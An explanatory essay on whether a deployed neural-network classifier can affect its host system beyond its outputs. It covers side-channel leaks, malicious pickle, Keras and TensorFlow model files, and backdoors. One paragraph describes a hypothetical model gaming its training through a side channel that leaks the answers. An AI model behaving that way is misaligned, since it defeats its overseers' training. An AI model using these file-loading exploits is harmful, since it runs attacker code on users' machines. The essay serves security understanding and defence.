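# What a trained neural network classifier can and cannot do to its host system at runtime

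## What runs when a trained classifier is deployed?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed list of labels. Mail services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary messages, and hospitals use them to sort X-ray images. Most current classifiers for images, sound and text are neural networks, which are long sequences of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic come from training, a procedure that adjusts them until the results fit a large set of examples. Engineers then save the constants to a file and install it on a server, a phone or a car, which repeats the same arithmetic for every new input. Engineers call this stage inference, and they call one run of the arithmetic, from an input to its outputs, a forward pass.

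The machine that runs a trained classifier usually also runs other software and holds other data, and the classifier often comes from people its user has never met. It therefore matters for security whether the classifier can do anything to the host system besides return a label. The host system is the process, operating system and hardware on which the classifier runs. The answer depends on which parts of a deployed classifier are instructions and which are only numbers.

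A network's weights are the constants that training fixes. The computation graph is a separate list of the operations to apply to the weights and the input, in order. A widely used definition comes from ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open file format for moving models between software. In ONNX, a graph is a list of nodes, each of which calls one named operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The graph may not contain cycles, and no node may use a value that a later node produces. ONNX stores the weights alongside the nodes as named arrays of constants. The runtime is the software that loads a model and carries out its graph. Common examples are PyTorch, TensorFlow and ONNX Runtime.

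### A forward pass by hand

Take a classifier with two labels, A and B, whose input is a pair of numbers. Training has left it with one row of weights for each label, (1, −1) for A and (0.5, 1) for B. Each label also has one further constant, the bias, which is 0 for A and −0.5 for B. For the input (2, 1), the runtime multiplies each input number by the matching weight, adds the products and then adds the bias:

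- score for A: (1 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + 0 = 1
- score for B: (0.5 × 2) + (1 × 1) − 0.5 = 1.5

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The two powers are about 2.72 and 4.48, which sum to 7.20, so A's probability is 2.72 / 7.20, or about 0.38, and B's is about 0.62. The program that called the classifier takes the label with the larger probability, which is B.

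The graph for this calculation needs three nodes: a matrix multiplication, an addition and a softmax. ONNX's introductory guide also writes the linear part as a "MatMul" node followed by an "Add" node. If training had given B a bias of −1.5 instead, B's score would fall to 0.5, the two probabilities would swap, and the answer would be A. The runtime would still execute the same three operations in the same order.

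Larger networks put hidden layers between the input and the scores. A hidden layer performs the same multiplication and addition, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. With weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂, a network with one hidden layer computes

h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

scores = W₂h + b₂

Without the nonlinear step, the two layers would be equivalent to one, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which has one matrix and one bias. Image classifiers often stack dozens of layers, many of them convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. A language model also outputs probabilities, one for each possible next word or word fragment, but other software runs it in a loop and feeds each choice back in.

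### One request through the stack

Suppose a user uploads a photograph to a website that labels pictures. The site's server has already loaded the model. Loading and running the model takes two calls, both shown in ONNX Runtime's *api summary*. The first creates a session from a model file, and the second passes inputs to it and receives the outputs.

An ONNX file holds the graph's inputs and outputs, its nodes and its constant arrays. The example input in Microsoft's *graphs and ir*, a guide to the format, is a 1 × 3 × 224 × 224 array, which represents one picture with three colour values for each pixel. PyTorch's *torch.export API Reference* (2025) similarly describes an exported program as containing a graph and a separate dictionary of weight values. In the graphs that PyTorch's *torch.export* (2025) describes, the weights are inputs, just as the picture is. The loader, the part of the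 runtime that reads the file, turns its bytes into these structures, although some file formats can also carry code that runs during loading.

ONNX Runtime then builds its own copy of the graph in memory and rewrites it into a faster equivalent. It divides this new graph among "execution providers", each a collection of kernels for one kind of hardware. A kernel here is a compiled routine that carries out one operation, not an operating system kernel. A default provider runs whatever the specialised hardware cannot. ONNX does not require this design. A runtime may instead translate the whole graph into a new executable program, or a chip may implement the graph directly. A compiled model does contain new machine instructions, which the compiler derives from the operations in the graph.

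When the photograph arrives, ordinary software decodes the image file into the 150,528 numbers. Many sites then pass the numbers to a dedicated server program. NVIDIA's *Triton Architecture* describes one such server. A request arrives over a web protocol and goes to the model's scheduler, which may combine it with other requests into a batch. A backend runs the model on the batch, and the server returns the outputs.

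Much of the forward pass is matrix multiplication. On Arm processors, ONNX Runtime's matrix library uses vector instructions, each of which handles several numbers at once, according to Arm's *ONNX Runtime architecture with SME2 acceleration*. NVIDIA's library for its graphics processors (GPUs) contains several multiplication algorithms. In cudarc, a programming interface to that library, a function picks the fastest algorithm based on the matrices' dimensions, number type and arrangement in memory, without using the numbers inside them.

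All of this happens inside a process, and the operating system grants that process memory, processor time, and access to files and the network. The scores then go back to the calling program, which picks a label and uses it.

| Layer | What determines the instructions | What is only data |
|---|---|---|
| Calling program | Code from the site's developers | The photograph and the returned scores |
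| Server program | Its own code and configuration | Requests and batches |
| Loader | The runtime's code, plus any code that the file format allows | The rest of the file |
| Computation graph | The operations that the model's maker chose | Weights, input and intermediate values |
| Kernels | Compiled library code; the choice of kernel depends on hardware, number type and array shape | The contents of the arrays |
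| Operating system and drivers | Their own code and the permissions of the process | The contents of the process's memory |
| Processor or GPU | The machine code of the kernels | Numbers in registers and memory |

The row for the computation graph needs qualification because a graph can contain a conditional or a loop, which lets a number influence which operations run. PyTorch's export tool normally records a straight list of operations, and it makes assumptions about the shapes of the inputs but not their values. To make a branch depend on a value, a developer must use a special control-flow operation. A number can then select one of the graph's branches but cannot add a new one.

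The choice of available operations has larger consequences. ONNX defines a graph as free of side effects, so its nodes only produce values, though a runtime may add operations beyond the standard set. TensorFlow is more permissive. An earlier version of its security policy explained that a graph may read and write files, send data over the network and start other processes, all with the permissions of the TensorFlow process. The current policy gives the example of a program that builds a file path from a string stored with the weights. A person who alters that string can redirect the file operation, even though the string is only data.

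### What persists between requests

A classifier's weights change only during training, not during inference. ONNX gives a training model separate methods for initialising the weights, performing a training step and performing inference, and the inference method has no side effects. A model meant only for inference is a stateless function, except that a random-number generator may keep its own state. Without such a generator, the same input should always give the same output. ONNX Runtime likewise declares in its code that calling a kernel leaves the kernel object unchanged, which lets several threads use one session at once.

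PyTorch's default export is looser because its graphs may contain operations that overwrite existing values. These graphs can use about 3,000 different operations. A conversion step produces a purely functional graph for inference, which can use about 2,000, or about 180 in the most reduced version.

Batch normalisation, a common layer in image classifiers, shows what can persist without that care. The layer rescales values by their mean and variance. In training mode it takes these statistics from the current batch and also updates a stored running average of each. With the setting in PyTorch's example, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's value. In evaluation mode the layer uses the stored averages without updating them, as comments in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.batchnorm* confirm. A deployed model belongs in evaluation mode, but a programmer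 can forget to switch modes. In a post on PyTorch's forum, *Resnet101 sensitive to previous evaluations in train mode?*, a user reported an output of 13.7692 from ResNet-101, an image classifier. After one pass in training mode and a return to evaluation mode, the output was 13.2980, although the user had performed no training step, probably because the pass had changed the running averages.

An older edition of PyTorch's *torch.export* documentation shows the functional graph for a layer that updates stored averages. The graph returns the new averages as extra outputs, marked as replacements for the stored ones. The arithmetic remains a pure function, and the surrounding software overwrites the stored values.

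Other state lies outside the network. The runtime may keep blocks of memory for reuse, the processor holds recent data in its caches, and the server keeps queues. NVIDIA's *Concurrent Model Execution* describes a server with three running copies of one model, where three requests run in parallel and a fourth has to wait. One user's request can therefore delay another's even though neither changes the model.

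### Who controls what

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, what they control and what they want. For a deployed classifier, the relevant parties are the model's maker, whoever supplies the inputs, other users of the machine, and the service's operator.

The maker chooses the graph and, through training, the weights. Several people may share this role. Under PyTorch's *Security Policy*, a model is untrusted if unknown developers created it or if it used data from unknown sources, so even someone who only contributed training examples counts as a maker. PyTorch's developers also recommend distributing weights and code separately. A user can then run a stranger's weights with code from a trusted source, so the stranger controls only the weights.

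A person who supplies inputs controls the bytes of the photograph's file and the pixel values decoded from them. This person normally cannot change the graph or the weights, but can often send many inputs and observe the answers. Other users of the machine run their own programs or models beside the classifier. TensorFlow's developers list the dangers of such sharing, including unwanted access to other users' data, exhaustion of resources, and side channels on the GPU. Side channels are unintended physical or timing effects that let an observer learn about a computation.

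The operator has the most control, because the operator picks the runtime, sets the permissions of the process, decides who else may use the machine, and writes or configures the calling program. TensorFlow's developers leave it to the operator to isolate customers from one another, and do not treat a lack of isolation as a flaw in TensorFlow. One person can hold more than one role. For example, a maker who later becomes a customer of the service controls the weights and some of the inputs.

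### The confinement claim

The idea of confining a program comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). Lampson wanted to run a borrowed program without letting it pass information to anyone but its caller. Such a program must be memoryless, meaning that it cannot keep information between calls. He treated confinement as a constraint that the surrounding system imposes on a running program, not as a property of the program itself. He also distinguished leaking information from failing to perform as advertised. A classifier that labels a diseased lung as healthy fails in the second way, and it can do so even when perfectly confined.

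Besides files and messages, Lampson's list of possible leaks included the bill for the service and the program's effect on the machine's speed, which another program could measure. Steven Byrnes's AI safety essay *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* draws a similar distinction. Some consequences of a processing step stay within the intended algorithm and would be the same if it ran on encrypted data in a sealed bunker under the ocean. Others pass through the physical world, as when a step causes an error in a neighbouring part of a memory chip.

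The confinement claim for classifiers is that a running model affects its host system only through the outputs it returns. This is broader than Lampson's problem because it covers damage to the host as well as leaks, but narrower because it covers only the forward pass, not the loading of the file or what the calling program does with the label. Every forward pass takes time, memory and electricity, but under the claim these effects do not depend on the particular numbers in the weights or input. If the claim holds, changing those numbers without changing the graph, the runtime, the array shapes or the returned outputs leaves the host in the same condition, apart from the memory that stores the numbers, and no other program on the host can detect a difference.

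## Why might a running model be able to act only through its outputs?

The case for the confinement claim has five premises:

1. Apart from the graph, the model file holds only numbers, so loading it runs no code of the maker's choosing.
2. The graph holds only arithmetic operations. None of them opens a file, uses the network or starts a process.
3. The kernels are correct for every value. Whatever numbers a kernel receives, it returns the right result and writes only to its own output array.
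4. Values do not choose memory addresses or system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system.
5. Physical effects do not matter. Time, heat and power either stay the same whatever the values are, or make no difference to anything else on the host.

If all five premises hold, new weights or a new input can change only the contents of arrays, and the only array that leaves the runtime is the output. Whether the premises about the file and the graph hold depends on the format, and TensorFlow's file-writing operations violate the one about the graph. A memory bug in a kernel would violate the premise about correctness.

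Ruling out damage to the host requires only that every address stay inside the model's own arrays. Ruling out leaks requires the stronger premise that addresses do not vary with the values at all, because another program may be able to observe which parts of memory the model uses.

### Why most layers run the same instructions for any weights

A dense layer is the multiply-and-add step shown earlier, in which every output depends on every input. A simple kernel computes it with two nested loops, one over the outputs and one over the inputs. With 784 inputs and 512 outputs, it performs 512 × 784 = 401,408 multiplications, including those where the weight is zero. If the kernel counts rows and columns from zero and each weight takes four bytes, the weight in row i and column j is 4 × (784i + j) bytes from the start of the array. The weights' values affect neither the loop limits, which depend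 on the array's shape, nor the addresses, which depend on the shape and the position within the array.

Convolutions work the same way. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour picture multiplies 27 weights by 27 pixel values at each position. A 224 × 224 picture with padded edges has 50,176 positions, so each filter needs 1,354,752 multiplications, whatever the picture shows. Faster kernels divide up the work differently, but their operations still normally depend on the shapes of the arrays, not the values in them. A kernel that skipped zeros to save time would be an exception.

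Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018), in *Privado*, examined the source code of Torch, a forerunner of PyTorch, and found that matrix multiplication and, during inference, batch normalisation perform the same operations whatever the input. They also cite an estimate that convolutions account for over 90% of the computation in many modern networks. *Visor* (2020), which describes a system for analysing private video in the cloud, likewise treats memory accesses as independent of the input for the vast majority of operations in convolutional networks.

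A common way of speeding up neural networks on GPUs depends on the network running the same kernels whatever values it processes. PyTorch's *CUDAGraph Trees* (2023) explains that the runtime can record a series of kernels once and then replay it with a single command. Each replay runs the same kernels with the same arguments at the same memory addresses, and only the values stored at those addresses may change. A network that needed different kernels for different values would therefore give wrong answers when replayed. Within each kernel, however, a value could still select a branch.

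### Where values do steer execution

Some common operations break the pattern:

| Operation | What the values decide |
|---|---|
| ReLU or max-pooling, when the code uses a branch | Whether the program carries out an assignment |
| Embedding lookup and gather | Which rows of a table the program reads |
| Top-k | Which entries remain and, if k is itself computed, how many |
| Non-maximum suppression | Which of several overlapping boxes in a picture remain, and how many |
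| Operations with dynamic shapes, such as NonZero and Range | The size of the result |
| Expert routing | Which sub-networks process each piece of the input |
| Early exit | Whether the later layers run at all |
| If and Loop | Which branch runs, or how many times a step repeats |

Torch implemented ReLU, the max(0, x) step in a hidden layer, with a branch. The program overwrote a number if it was at or below a threshold and otherwise did nothing. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small square of an array, used a similar branch. Grover and colleagues found this "assign-or-nothing" pattern in 15 of Torch's 18 activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers.

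Grover and colleagues ran two classifiers inside an enclave, a region of memory that the processor keeps the operating system from reading. The operating system still managed the enclave's memory and could limit it to as little as one page, or block, at a time. Each move to another page then caused a fault that revealed the page number to the operating system, and therefore whether the program had taken the ReLU branch. The researchers recorded the pattern of branches for up to 10,000 of their own images and trained a simple second classifier to predict the label from the pattern at the last ReLU layer. The pattern reveals only one bit for each number passed to ReLU, but those bits were enough to identify the label.

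The second classifier found the label of an encrypted image of a handwritten digit 97% of the time, while the original network was right 99% of the time. For small colour photographs, the figures were 71% and 79%. These results are for an attacker with a complete record of memory accesses, which an ordinary program on the same machine would not have. They still refute the strict version of the premise about addresses for Torch as it was written at the time.

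Grover and colleagues fixed this by replacing the branches with an instruction that performs the same steps whether or not its condition holds. The change slowed 11 networks by an average of 17.18%. NVIDIA's *Handling Dynamic Patterns* gives a similar example from training code. An early version of PyTorch multiplied a set of numbers by a coefficient only if the coefficient was below 1. A later version caps the coefficient at 1 and always multiplies. Removing branches does not remove every timing difference, and *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) cites earlier work that identified a network's activation function from its execution time.

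Lookups are harder to fix because their purpose is to read a chosen address. An embedding table stores one row of numbers for each word, film or other item. Mathematically, a lookup is a matrix multiplication that selects rows, but *LAORAM* (2021), which deals with recommendation systems, notes that these tables can reach terabytes, so real programs fetch only the rows they need. The item number then determines the memory address, and anyone who observes that address can learn which kind of film a user watches. A text classifier uses the same operation to turn words into numbers.

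The more general operation, gather, takes its row numbers from any array of whole numbers, including one the network has just computed. ONNX's *Gather* specification requires every row number to lie within the table and treats any other as an error. If the kernel checks this correctly, the values determine which address is read but cannot cause a read outside the table, so gather can leak information without causing damage.

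In some operations, the input values affect the size of the output array. *SoD²* (Niu, Agrawal and Ren, 2024) sorts 150 ONNX operations by what determines the shape of their results. For convolution, matrix multiplication, ReLU and softmax, the shape depends only on the input shapes. For Range, Reshape and top-k, it also depends on some of the input values. For NonZero, which lists the positions of an array's nonzero entries, the size of the result is known only after the operation has run. Gather is in the same group as convolution because its input values affect which addresses it reads, but not the shape of its result.

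Non-maximum suppression, which object detectors use to remove duplicate boxes, can also return different numbers of results. ONNX's *NonMaxSuppression* operator discards boxes whose overlap exceeds a threshold and returns one row for each remaining box, so a picture of a crowd can produce a longer array than a picture of an empty street.

A change of shape can affect the host considerably. When Niu and colleagues ran an object detector on a Samsung phone's GPU and gave it an input of a new shape, the runtime spent about 32 seconds preparing, mostly allocating memory, before a forward pass of about 0.1 seconds. That runtime was unusually slow to adapt, but any runtime that sizes its memory to fit the result may have to request more from the operating system. A value can then influence a system call, but only by changing how much memory the runtime requests.

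Expert routing and early exit change how much of the network runs. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small gating network that sends each piece of the input to a few of them. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) recommends that operators treat a record of these choices as sensitive, because it can expose a user's text. In some other sparse layers, the input also determines which weights are used. *TENNOR* (2026), which describes a system for running networks privately, reads every neuron's weights in its dense layer, but notes that stacking several sparse layers would make the memory accesses depend on the data. An early-exit network stops after a few layers if the confidence score for its first answer is high enough, so an easy picture takes less time than a hard one.

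An ordinary image classifier can avoid all of these operations. If it consists of convolutions, additions, pooling and softmax, and its kernels do not branch on values, even the strict form of the premise about addresses holds. The strict form fails for most text classifiers, object detectors and mixture-of-experts models, but correct bounds checks still keep their addresses inside their own arrays.

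### Why a program without system calls can still leak

Lampson sorted the ways in which a borrowed program might leak a customer's data to its owner into three kinds:

- Storage channels use something that the system keeps and another program can read, such as a file or a message.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the owner is entitled to see, such as the bill for the service.
- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the machine.

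One of the storage channels needs only permission to read. Suppose the operating system prevents any program from writing to a file while another has it open for reading. The borrowed program opens a file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. A second program, run by the borrowed program's owner, tries to write to the file and receives a 1 if the attempt fails or a 0 if it succeeds. With two more files as clocks, the programs can send a continuous stream of bits. A forward pass that opens no files cannot use this method.

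The load on the machine is harder to rule out. Lampson considered total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, but rejected it as impractical. He noted that even implicit calls can leak information. The operating system moves a program's memory to and from the disk and divides processor time among programs without being explicitly asked. A program that varies how often it needs memory from the disk can slow another program in a pattern that the other program can measure. This channel may be noisy and slow, but with suitable coding it can carry a message reliably as long as the effect is not zero. A classifier with gigabytes of weights depends on the same operating system services.

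Lampson's remedy was masking, in which the caller, not the borrowed program, determines what goes into legitimate and covert channels. The operating system must enforce this, perhaps by slowing the program down. For a dense or convolutional network with fixed shapes, much of the masking requires no extra work, because the caller can calculate the number of operations before the pass begins. An early-exit network would need delays so that every request took as long as the slowest. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply, *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, that closing storage and legitimate channels adds little overhead but that closing covert channels causes an unreasonable loss of speed.

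### The argument from training

In Lampson's paper, the owner of the borrowed program wants the data. Most classifiers are trained without any such purpose. This suggests a separate argument for the confinement claim, that a breach is unlikely even if it is possible.

Training scores the network with a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the correct answers. For an input x with correct answer y, the loss is

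L(w) = ℓ(f(x; w), y)

where w stands for the weights, f for the network and ℓ for the measure of error. Backpropagation, the usual method, uses the chain rule to calculate how L would change with each weight, and then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. The weights enter the formula only through the outputs. If two sets of weights give the same outputs on the training examples, they receive the same loss, even if one of them makes the processor run hotter. Ordinary training therefore gives no pressure towards an effect on the host that leaves the outputs and the recorded loss unchanged.

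If the loss depends only on a network's outputs, training neither rewards nor penalises the network's other effects on its host. A set of weights could disturb the host by accident, and training would not correct it. But a useful breach, such as sending a readable message by varying the load on the machine, would need many weights to take coordinated values, and nothing in the loss favours that coordination. If a team also scored networks on measured speed or power consumption, training would reward a physical effect directly.

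A breach that lowers the loss is a more difficult case. *Gradient hacking via actual hacking*, an essay on AI safety, notes that training runs on real hardware and possibly faulty software. It compares this to cryptography, where timing attacks have defeated methods that were secure in theory. The essay describes a hypothetical model that pursues its own goal and finds a side channel that leaks the correct answers during training. By copying them, the model could reduce its loss to almost zero, and further training would then barely change the model.

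Backpropagation does not guide training towards a channel other than the model's outputs, because it differentiates the formulas in the graph, not the behaviour of the machine. Suppose certain weights would cause a memory error that made the recorded loss too small. The gradient calculated at nearby weights would not reflect this error, so training could reach the weights that cause it only by chance or for some unrelated reason, though it might stay there once it did.

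The leak would also have to carry information into the model. Another essay, *Side-channels*, argues that inward channels are easier to close than outward ones. It proposes a sandbox (an enforced limit on what a computation can use) with error-correcting memory and no clock, network access or source of randomness. A standard classifier's graph already lacks a clock and a network connection.

### Two searches that used the machine itself

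The reply about backpropagation does not apply to methods that run each candidate on a real machine and keep whatever scores best. In two experiments, such methods produced solutions that depended on details of the hardware or its arithmetic.

OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network with no nonlinear steps between its layers. Mathematically, its three layers of weights are equivalent to one. But computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, the smallest normal number is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸, and TensorFlow's own operations replaced anything smaller with zero. Because of this replacement, called underflow, expressions that are equal in algebra can give different results. If m is that smallest number, a = 0.4m, b = 0.5m and c = 1/m, then (a + b) × c gives 0 because the sum underflows before the multiplication, but a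 × c + b × c gives 0.9.

OpenAI researchers trained a linear network to recognise handwritten digits, scaling its intermediate results down by a factor of 2¹²⁵ so that underflow would matter. With backpropagation, the network reached 94% accuracy on the training images and 92% on new ones. They then trained the same network with evolution strategies, which try random variations of the weights, measure how each performs, and move the weights towards the better ones. Accuracy rose to over 99% on the training images and 96.7% on new ones. OpenAI attributes the gain to the nonlinear effects of underflow, which backpropagation could not exploit because differentiation software ignores them.

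The second experiment, described in *The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002), used electronic circuits instead of a neural network. The aim was to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, from ten transistors and no capacitors. A computer set the switches that connected the transistors, measured each physical circuit, and bred new designs from the best. Oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, so Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

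Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and those signals stayed steady for the 2 milliseconds of each measurement. Tracks on the circuit board, connected through an open switch with very high electrical resistance, served as an aerial. The output voltage of such a circuit often rose when a person's hand came close to it. In earlier experiments, some circuits had stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope measuring them, because current had been flowing to earth through it. Other oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

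Both experiments show that a search can exploit properties of the machine that its designers left out of their description, if those properties raise the measured score. In both, the exploited property also improved the output, as expected from the argument from training. Underflow changed the linear network's answers but gave it no access to anything else on the host, so the result does not contradict the confinement claim. It does show that the function a computer runs can differ from the function on paper, which can also happen when a runtime adds numbers in a different order.

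The radio is closer to a breach, because it used a physical channel that nobody had provided. But that channel carried signals inward, and the evolutionary search had freedoms that classifier training lacks, since training cannot rewire the processor. Bird and Layzell list three conditions for a device to develop a new sensor: it exists in the physical world, its parts have no fixed roles, and those parts respond to many kinds of influence. A classifier's weight has a fixed role as a number in a multiplication, and digital circuits are designed to suppress the small electrical variations that the evolved circuits used. Even so, teams that train many networks with backpropagation and keep the one with the best measured score are adding a weak evolutionary search to the training.

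The argument from training doesn't apply to a model made by an attacker, who can write the weights by hand, or measure a physical effect on a real machine and reward it directly. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), for example, the attacker exploits small numerical differences between devices to plant behaviour that appears only on a chosen type of processor. The argument also doesn't cover inputs, since a stranger who sends pictures to an honestly trained classifier can search for harmful values in the same way. Against either kind of attacker, only the five premises support the confinement claim.

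## When does a model file contain more than numbers?

A downloaded model is usually a folder that holds the weights, often a configuration file listing the layers and their sizes, and sometimes Python source code. The first two premises of the confinement claim require that loading this folder runs no code of the maker's choosing, and that the graph contains only arithmetic. Several common formats let the maker's code run while the user loads the model. TensorFlow graphs can use files and the network each time the model runs. Malware hidden in the weights does nothing until another program extracts it.

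### How a pickle file rebuilds an object

Python's standard module for saving objects is pickle, which PyTorch and the machine-learning library scikit-learn both use. A pickle file is a short program for rebuilding an object. It runs on a small virtual machine, software that carries out its own set of instructions. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 of these instructions. The machine keeps its intermediate results on a stack, from which it normally takes the newest item first.

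Most of the instructions create plain values such as numbers and lists. For anything more complex, the author of a class can name a function that will rebuild the object, and pickle writes that function's name and arguments into the file. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, give the example of an array class whose rebuilding function reads weights from a named file. Loading such an array takes four steps:

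1. An import instruction finds the function by name and puts it on the stack.
2. Other instructions put the arguments on the stack, in this case the name of the weights file.
3. A call instruction removes the function and its arguments, runs the function and puts the result on the stack.
4. A stop instruction returns the top object to the program that asked for the model.

The format does not limit the import instruction to functions that rebuild models. If the file names a function that runs operating system commands, the call instruction runs the file maker's command with all the permissions of the process, before the user has a model to inspect. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011.

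Code in a pickle can also change the model itself. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in 2024, demonstrates this with the language model GPT-2-XL. One payload, which added less than 0.1% to the file's size, altered a few weights in memory during loading so that the model treated drinking bleach as a cure for flu. The file still contained the original weights, so a comparison of stored weights would have found no difference. Another payload recorded users' text and returned it when an input contained a secret word.

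Pickle remains common on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories, all created between July 2025 and June 2026. Qin, Li and colleagues also checked doubtful files individually, whereas Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions. The lower figure suggests that new popular models mostly avoid pickle, while older ones still circulate. The most popular pickle file in the newer sample had 7.2 million downloads a month.

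Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has limited the damage by accepting only a short list of functions that rebuild arrays and simple values, unless the user switches this protection off. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that the restricted loader refused at least one model in 15.4% of them. Some libraries responded by switching the protection off, including the text-processing library flair, whose models use functions outside the list.

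Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which makes a separate list of allowed functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find the functions a harmless model could use, and blocks the rest during loading. In their tests it stopped all 84 malicious models but also refused 51 of 252 harmless ones. An attacker could still try to do harm by combining allowed functions.

### Settings advertised as safe

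Replacing pickle with a plain text format does not necessarily keep executable code out of a model file. Keras, a library for building neural networks, stores a model's structure in JSON, a text format for structured data. Its Lambda layer lets a developer put an arbitrary Python expression between two ordinary layers. The saved model can contain the expression's compiled code, which runs when someone loads the file. Keras blocks such code from loading in safe mode, which is on by default.

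In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared five machine-learning frameworks and five model-sharing sites. They then searched for flaws in the two options that promised both safety and a complete model, Keras's safe mode and Skops (a format for scikit-learn models). They found three previously unknown flaws in each, and all six let a model file run arbitrary code during loading.

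One of the Keras flaws let a model call Python functions without a Lambda layer. The JSON file could name an ordinary function in place of a layer, and Keras would import and call it. The developers then restricted imports to a few trusted modules, mainly Keras's own. The researchers found a function inside Keras that switches safe mode off, and built a model that called it. The remaining Keras flaw involved an older file format, for which Keras ignored the safe mode setting without warning the user.

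In Skops, two flaws arose because the safety check examined one part of an entry in the file and the loader acted on another. An entry could therefore pass the check with a harmless name while the loader used a dangerous function. The last flaw was in a tool that writes descriptions of models. If a file was not in the expected archive format, the tool loaded it as a pickle without warning.

The developers have fixed all six flaws, but many users install old versions. Keras versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer releases. Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, because "models are code". A loader that turns text into arbitrary Python objects has much the same power as pickle's virtual machine, and it is safe only if every check is correct.

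Digregorio and colleagues also asked users how comfortable they would feel loading a shared model, on a scale from 1 to 10. The survey did not mention security in advance, and 53 of the 62 respondents had shared or loaded models before. Turning on Keras's safe mode raised average comfort from 4.5 to 7.8, and the share of respondents worried about arbitrary code fell from 83% to 15%. PyTorch's weights-only setting raised comfort less, from 5.9 to 7.0. The sample was small and came partly from social media. Some extra comfort is reasonable, since safe mode does block the simplest Lambda attack, but safe mode also has three serious flaws, so concern fell further than it should have.

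### Code that comes beside the weights

Some model repositories openly include code from the model's maker. A researcher who invents a new kind of layer has to publish Python code for it, since existing libraries cannot build the layer from a configuration file. Hugging Face's transformers library downloads and runs this code if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. PyTorch Hub, a similar service, has a `trust_repo` option.

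*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) searched five model-sharing sites for such code and found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%) and in all 26 on PyTorch Hub. None of the five sites sandboxes the code during loading. In online discussions, many developers thought the trust option only let the library read a model's description.

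These figures measure exposure to possible attacks and don't show how many attacks occurred. One of the study's tools flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings there were "assert" statements, a common and mostly harmless way of checking for errors. Another tool searched for traces of known malware, and 83% of its matches on Hugging Face were for the signature of a 3D graphics format.

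Configuration files can cause the same problem less visibly. Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, found flaws in three libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple. All three used a tool called Hydra, which creates an object from a class named in a configuration file. Hydra also accepts the name of any other Python function and calls it with arguments from the same file. A configuration file from an untrusted source could therefore run code, even though it contained only text.

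The companies have fixed their libraries, and as of December 2025 Unit 42 had found no attacks that used the flaws. NVIDIA's fix checks the object that Python imports as well as its name, because a path that begins inside a trusted library can lead to a dangerous function elsewhere.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to replace pickle. A safetensors file contains arrays of weights and one block of descriptive text. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a loader that follows the format executes no code from the file.

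The weights do not specify which multiplications to perform. Architecture code has to supply that information, and security depends on where the user gets that code. In the safest arrangement, a trusted library already contains the architecture. The configuration file supplies only simple values, such as the number of layers, which the library passes to a fixed set of classes. A stranger who supplies the model then controls only the weights and a few settings. This arrangement is consistent with PyTorch's advice to distribute weights and code separately.

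Safetensors offers little protection if the architecture code comes from the same untrusted source as the weights. The libraries from Salesforce and Apple loaded weights only from safetensors files, but both were vulnerable through their configurations. Apple's library could read malicious configuration text from the safetensors file's metadata. The format worked as designed, but the library passed this text, which was harmless on its own, to a tool that could run code.

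An old pickle file can also remain in a repository after the model is converted to a safer format. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories offering both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month. The safer copy does not protect a program that loads the pickle version.

### Operations that run at every query

Even if loading a model file runs no code, the graph it contains may do more than arithmetic. SavedModel, TensorFlow's own format, stores the complete graph, including any file or network operations. TensorFlow's security policy, in a section headed "TensorFlow models are programs", advises users to assume that a process loading a stranger's graph is running arbitrary code. Under the policy, the developers treat memory corruption by an operation as a security issue only if a harmless production model could trigger it.

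*TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators*, from the security company JFrog, gives a minimal example of a model that returns its input plus 2. On each call, the model also overwrites the file that lists who may log in to the machine. The output is correct and shows no sign of the overwrite. Banning all file operations would break legitimate models, many of which read their input from a file that the user names.

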